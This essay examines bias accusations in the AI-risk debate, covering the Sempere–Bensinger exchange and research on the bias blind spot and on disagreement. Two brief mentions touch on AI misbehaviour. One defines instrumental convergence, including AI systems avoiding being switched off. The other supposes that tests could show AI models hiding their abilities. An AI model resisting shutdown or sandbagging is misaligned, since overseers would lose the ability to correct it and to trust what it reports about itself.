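The sign-flip objection is that an equally plausible motive could explain the opposite belief. It works because an imaginative critic can find a motive for any belief. If the critic was certain to find one whether the belief was true or false, finding it has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the belief is true. The reader who raised the objection accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence.

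Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) makes the objection more generally. Alexander says that a critic could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist near San Francisco. People might support colonies on the moon because they grew up on science fiction or because Boeing lobbies for contracts, and might oppose them because they are fond of forests and grassland or dislike new technology. Some of these biases may not be separate from the opinions they are supposed to explain. Saying that "anti-tech populism" makes people want to regulate technology companies may only repeat that they want to regulate them.

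Alexander also finds it hard to say whose opinion should be discounted for bias. When a teacher and a plumber argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake and seems more biased. But when King Edward and a Jew argue about whether to expel the Jews from England, the Jew has far more at stake, and it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. The person most affected may be both the most biased and the best informed. Staff at AI companies are in this position, because they know the newest models better than outsiders and would lose more money if the world stopped building them.

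Alexander doesn't solve this problem, but one of his commenters suggests part of an answer. Whether to expel people is a question of what to do, so the harm to them counts directly. Whether cigarettes are dangerous is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on how much it would hurt a tobacco executive. The chance that AI causes extinction is also a question of fact, and having a lot to lose doesn't give anyone a special claim to be right about it. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of what to do, and everyone who might die has a claim to be heard on that part.

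Alexander also complains that a charge of bias leaves the accused with nothing to do. Someone who is told he holds an opinion only because of his upbringing can reconsider it, but if it still seems right, it would be odd to drop it or to keep it and feel guilty. A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggests a more useful accusation, which names a particular fact the other person may have missed because of his background and tells him where to find it. A critic of an AI executive could, for example, point him to a specific failed safety test, which he could then read about and answer.

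Even when a bias certainly exists, its size matters more than its direction. Suppose a campaigner puts the risk at 20% and everybody agrees that her friends' admiration has inflated her estimate. Her unbiased estimate would be about 17% if the admiration inflated it by a fifth, but 1% if the admiration multiplied it by twenty. These estimates would justify very different policies, and knowing that she is biased doesn't help to choose between them. We also can't assume that the biases on the two sides cancel out, because they may differ in size.

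Alexander does think it is fair to raise a bias in some circumstances. The bias may surprise readers, as when they learn that the company selling a drug also ran the trial. Someone may have measured it, for instance by finding that 90% of social scientists belong to one party. Or a less biased source may be available, such as a laboratory with no ties to drug companies.

Most accusations of motive in debates about AI risk do badly by these standards. Everyone already knows that an AI executive makes money from AI and that a campaigner gets paid to campaign. It would be more informative to learn that an AI company had secretly funded a supposedly independent report. Less biased sources are available for some questions, such as how well a model can hack, which a government institute can test. They are harder to find on the risk of extinction, because most people who have studied it closely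 have done so at an AI company, in the AI safety community or as known critics of one of these groups.

Researchers could in principle measure whether owning shares affects employees' risk estimates by comparing employees who own a lot of shares with colleagues who do the same work and own few. A gap would give a rough measure of the suspected bias, although people who expect AI to go well may also choose to hold more shares.

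### Selection without bad motives

The evidence a reader sees can be lopsided even if everyone involved is honest. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was true of AI risk. He wrote that a community of clever people had spent years working out arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against, and he thought this was a strong reason for doubt. A newcomer who reads everything will find many sophisticated arguments on one side and few on the other, and might have found the same even if the danger were small.

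Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, replied that people had possibly put more effort into arguing against AI risk, but that this effort was shallower. It produced objections that could win an argument at the office or fill a newspaper column, rather than the kind a person finds by working on the subject full time. He also thought the imbalance in effort mattered less than it used to, because few arguments were left to find. A tenfold difference in effort has a large effect on who finds the tenth argument, but little on who finds the thousandth.

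To illustrate his point, suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, and a month of one person's work has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. Ten people look for arguments that AI is dangerous and one person looks for arguments that it isn't. After a month, the ten will have found about 13 and the one about two. After 30 months, the ten will have found all 20 and the one about 19. The arguments available to a reader therefore give a badly distorted picture in the first month but a fair one by the thirtieth.

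The model supports Bensinger only if the lone searcher keeps searching. If the other side's work really was shallow, people on that side may have found the easy objections many times and never reached the difficult ones, which is close to Sempere's worry. The available arguments also change. Sempere doubted that all the old concerns applied to deep learning, the method behind present AI systems. Bensinger thought deep learning made the danger greater because it gives developers so little control over what happens inside a system. These considerations hardly existed when people first wrote about AI risk, so neither side had spent long looking for arguments about them.

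More people, including Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, have since made a serious effort to find arguments for the other side. Barnett's stake in the company doesn't make his search less useful, since readers can check the arguments he finds.

Selection can also affect which arguments people remember. Some researchers estimate the danger from AI by listing the steps that would have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. Nate Soares had argued that this method is biased towards low answers. Sempere's acquaintances talked as though Soares had refuted the method, and Sempere felt some pressure to treat the matter as settled. He wanted to give Soares's argument only some weight. Bensinger found Soares persuasive but agreed that "debunked" was too strong, and praised Sempere for resisting the pressure if people around him were saying that.

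They disagreed more about the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people who work on AI live. Sempere had noticed that people who move there often become more worried about AI, and suspected social pressure. Bensinger accepted that there was some, but thought the opposite pressure was stronger everywhere else. He wrote that the idea of machines killing everyone sounded weird to him too, and that he had needed time and like-minded company before he could weigh the arguments properly. So Sempere could explain the same change of mind as giving in to social pressure, and Bensinger could explain it as escaping from it. The people who moved may also have met new arguments.

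Bensinger recommended looking at the arguments directly instead of wondering what the whole world might have missed. This is good advice for anyone with the time and knowledge to follow it, but examining existing arguments can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. A funder of AI risk work could do more to find such arguments by paying capable people to spend a year looking for the best arguments on the side the funder doubts, and publishing whatever they find.

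## Why each side sees bias in the other

Sempere and Bensinger agreed that social pressure affects what people believe about AI, but each thought it was strongest among people who disagreed with him. Either could be right, but people generally see more bias in others than in themselves, even when they don't disagree with them.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, without calling them biases. One was the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances. Asked to rate susceptibility from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves a mean of 5.3 and the average American 6.8. Stanford students might be less biased than most people, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 0.8 points. Travellers at San Francisco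 airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers.

The students thought they were at least as likely as their classmates to put off work, fear public speaking and underestimate how long a job would take, so they didn't see themselves as better in every way. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people notice these failings, if only afterwards, whereas a biased judgment feels like any other judgment. Vanity probably matters too, since the travellers mainly exempted themselves from biases that reflect badly on a person.

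In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) accepted that an objective measure would rate them lower. Some of the others were right, because some students really are better than average. But if half the group were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, so at least 14 of those who denied it were wrong.

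The last experiment put students in pairs and gave them a test of "social intelligence" with invented scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than the other student did. Students in these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own. Nearly all of this difference came from the students with high scores, who saw their partner's complaints about the test as defensive, but not their own praise of it.

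These samples were small, but the main result has held up well. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, in a study registered in advance. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They also claimed fewer ordinary failings such as procrastination, by about a third of a standard deviation. Wanting to think well of oneself may therefore explain more of the blind spot than the first experiments suggested.

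### Taking one's own view for the facts

Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the blind spot experiments, had worked with Andrew Ward on a broader idea called naive realism. Naive realists think their own views simply reflect the facts, so they expect other reasonable people to agree once they know those facts. According to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of an interview with Ross, he and Ward concluded in 1995 that people start political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will soon narrow the disagreement, but that this confidence rarely lasts. If an opponent still disagrees after hearing the facts, bias seems the obvious explanation.

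In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross (1995) asked 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students how much they sympathised with women in six stories who chose to have an abortion. The students also guessed how typical supporters of each side would answer. The pro-choice students were about two points more sympathetic, but they guessed a gap of 3.3 points, and the pro-life students guessed 3.7. Students on both sides also thought that ideology influenced their own views less than those of their opponents, or even their allies.

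In a second study, about an incident of racial violence, people who took neither side also exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives, so hostility to the other side can't be the whole explanation. People who know the AI debate only from the outside may likewise overestimate how far apart the two camps are.

### Love for one's own side and hate for the other

People also attribute different kinds of motive to the two sides of a conflict. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked Democrats and Republicans to explain either their own side's part in political conflict or their opponents'. Participants rated how far that side was motivated by love of its own party and by hatred of the other. The researchers put similar questions about support for violence to representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266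 Palestinians. The table gives the average ratings, which can be compared only within a row.

| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side acted more from love than hate and the other side more from hate than love, though the Palestinians thought the two motives drove their own side almost equally. Democrats and Republicans showed the pattern equally. In a further sample, Israelis who thought hatred drove Palestinian violence were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was weak and doesn't establish which attitude came first.

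When Waytz and colleagues offered American partisans a payment for judging the other party accurately, they rated its love at 4.70 and its hate at 4.35, compared with 3.89 and 5.27 without the offer. This suggests that people can describe their opponents more generously when they have a reason to be accurate. But the offer may also have led them to guess how the other party would describe itself, which is a slightly different question.

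Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern in samples of 635 and 641 American partisans, although they hadn't preregistered their studies. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. None of this research was about AI. If the pattern applies there, people who think AI companies could kill everyone should be especially quick to see greed in the companies' leaders, and people who think campaigners could stop AI from curing diseases should be quick to see vanity or a love of control in the campaigners.

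### Weak grounds for calling an opponent biased

A person who knows about the blind spot can't dismiss an opponent just because he seems biased to her and she doesn't. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four other arguments she might use to dismiss an opponent who is about as capable and well informed as she is.

The crudest argument is close to Bulverism. Someone reasons that she is right, so her opponent must be wrong, and since he has the evidence and ability he needs, bias must explain his mistake. Anyone could use this argument against everyone who disagreed with them and never have to change their mind.

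An accusation of bias is stronger if the accuser can show that the evidence allows only one answer and that her opponent has seen that evidence. This is a fair argument against members of the Flat Earth Society who have looked at photographs taken from space. But in most disputes people care about, the evidence is much less clear.

Another argument relies on something known to distort people's judgment. At a school music contest, a man says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount his opinion without first assuming that Kirsten played better. Ballantyne accepts this, but points out that the father might also be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. People seldom look for such facts about their opponents, and they sometimes overestimate how biased others are. They also have to check their own judgment for a similar problem.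 A campaigner who discounts what AI company employees say because of their salaries should ask whether her own salary depends on people being afraid of AI.

Finally, she might say that one side must be biased, and that she has examined herself and found no bias. The philosopher Richard Fumerton argues roughly like this, claiming more self-knowledge than many other academics, though he admits that he risks sounding "like a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that introspection can't detect most biases. It can even make matters worse, because people remember how hard they tried to be fair and take the effort as a sign that they succeeded. He compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. The shortage can ruin her reasoning while she feels clear-headed, so rechecking her fuel calculation won't reassure her, and she needs an oxygen detector.

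Ballantyne concludes that people can reasonably dismiss their opponents less often than they would like, and so should hold their controversial opinions with less confidence. He makes an exception for easy cases such as Aksel's father. His argument doesn't imply that both sides of a dispute are equally biased, since both could underrate their own bias even if one is much more biased than the other. *Bias Defended*, a philosopher's reply to several critics, including Ballantyne, holds that an unbiased believer is generally in a stronger position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. That may be true, but it helps the unbiased believer only if she can tell that she is unbiased.

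### What the two sides disagree about

Opponents may also know different things. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert who hasn't come across an argument can't have rejected it out of bias, although some who didn't recognise the term may have known the idea under another name.

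Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give when they have plenty of time to explain themselves. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast (April 2018 to March 2026). The models sorted the premises of each argument into present facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They also inferred premises that speakers had left unstated.

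The podcast contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The models judged that one person couldn't in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. So optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly contradict each other, rather than making compatible claims.

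The models then looked for the premises where each contradiction began.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's estimates of the danger from AI are near opposite ends of the range, but both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one.

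These results count against the suspicion that people on the other side don't care whether everyone dies. They also make it harder to accuse opponents of ignoring compelling evidence, because the two sides mention present facts much more often than they disagree about them. But the results don't rule out motivated reasoning, which can easily affect forecasts.

Koçak and colleagues stress that they analysed the reasons people express, which may not be the reasons that produced their opinions. An executive who was optimistic because of his shares would still talk about forecasts on a podcast, since his financial interest wouldn't support his conclusion. The study therefore shows which arguments a critic would have to answer to refute him, but not what would change his mind. It also covers only guests on a single podcast. The models had to supply at least one missing premise for 76% of the conclusions,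 although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts with opposing views on AI risk to try to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. Koçak and colleagues say this project, like their own, traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes rather than to morals.

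People who start from very different expectations can continue to disagree widely even if neither side is biased. A naive realist in either group might nevertheless conclude that the other group was too biased to listen.

### Habits that might help

Ballantyne is pessimistic about people's ability to correct their own biases. People are often advised to argue against their first judgment. Psychologists consider this one of the better techniques, but he cites a warning that the harder people try, the more they may convince themselves that they were right. They may take their difficulty in thinking of objections as a sign that there are none.

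Saying in advance what would change one's mind may be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20. The practice therefore did little to reduce their disagreement, but it can still show whether someone responds consistently to evidence.

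Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She says she would raise her estimate to 35% if tests showed by the end of next year that AI models were hiding their abilities, and she thinks there is a 25% chance of that happening. To be consistent, she has to lower her estimate to 15% if the year ends without such a result, because 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. If she would keep it at 20% instead, she is making a mistake that anyone can point out without guessing at her motives. Likewise, a sceptic who says that passed safety tests reassure him should become more worried when a model fails one.

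Disclosing one's incentives helps the audience more than the speaker. A listener who knows that a speaker owns shares in an AI company can decide how much to discount what he says, but the speaker may sincerely believe the shares don't affect him. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a study in which doctors thought gifts from drug companies strongly affected their colleagues' judgment but not their own.

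People could also apply a motive explanation to their own side before using it on the other. Telling them about bias is unlikely to be enough, since only 24% of the Stanford students admitted to a bias they had just shown. One reason may be that people judge others by what they do but themselves by what they remember thinking. A campaigner could therefore examine her own side's conduct, for instance by checking whether her organisation has ever publicised a result that made AI look safer. She may also find it easier to admit to loyalty than to bias. Ballantyne notes that people readily say they are biased in favour of their friends and children, perhaps because they are proud of being loyal.

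If self-examination fails, someone else can judge. Journal editors already step aside when a friend submits a paper. Likewise, two people who bet on whether AI will show some dangerous ability could let a third person decide who won.

There is also a case for accusing people of bias openly. People who suspect that money or loyalty is distorting the debate but keep quiet will probably still act on the suspicion when they decide whom to trust or hire, and the person they suspect will have no chance to answer. When readers publicly questioned Barnett's and Yudkowsky's motives, both could reply with facts about their past.

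Open accusations can also do harm. Koçak and colleagues worry that a disagreement now mainly about forecasts and causes could harden into a conflict over identity and values, and mutual accusations of greed or cowardice would probably speed this up. Someone who thinks a motive is worth mentioning can reduce the harm by describing her own motives too. Someone who has warned about AI for years could say that she would enjoy being proved right and would lose friends if she changed her mind. She might also truthfully say that she would love to be wrong, because she wants the medicines that safe AI could produce.
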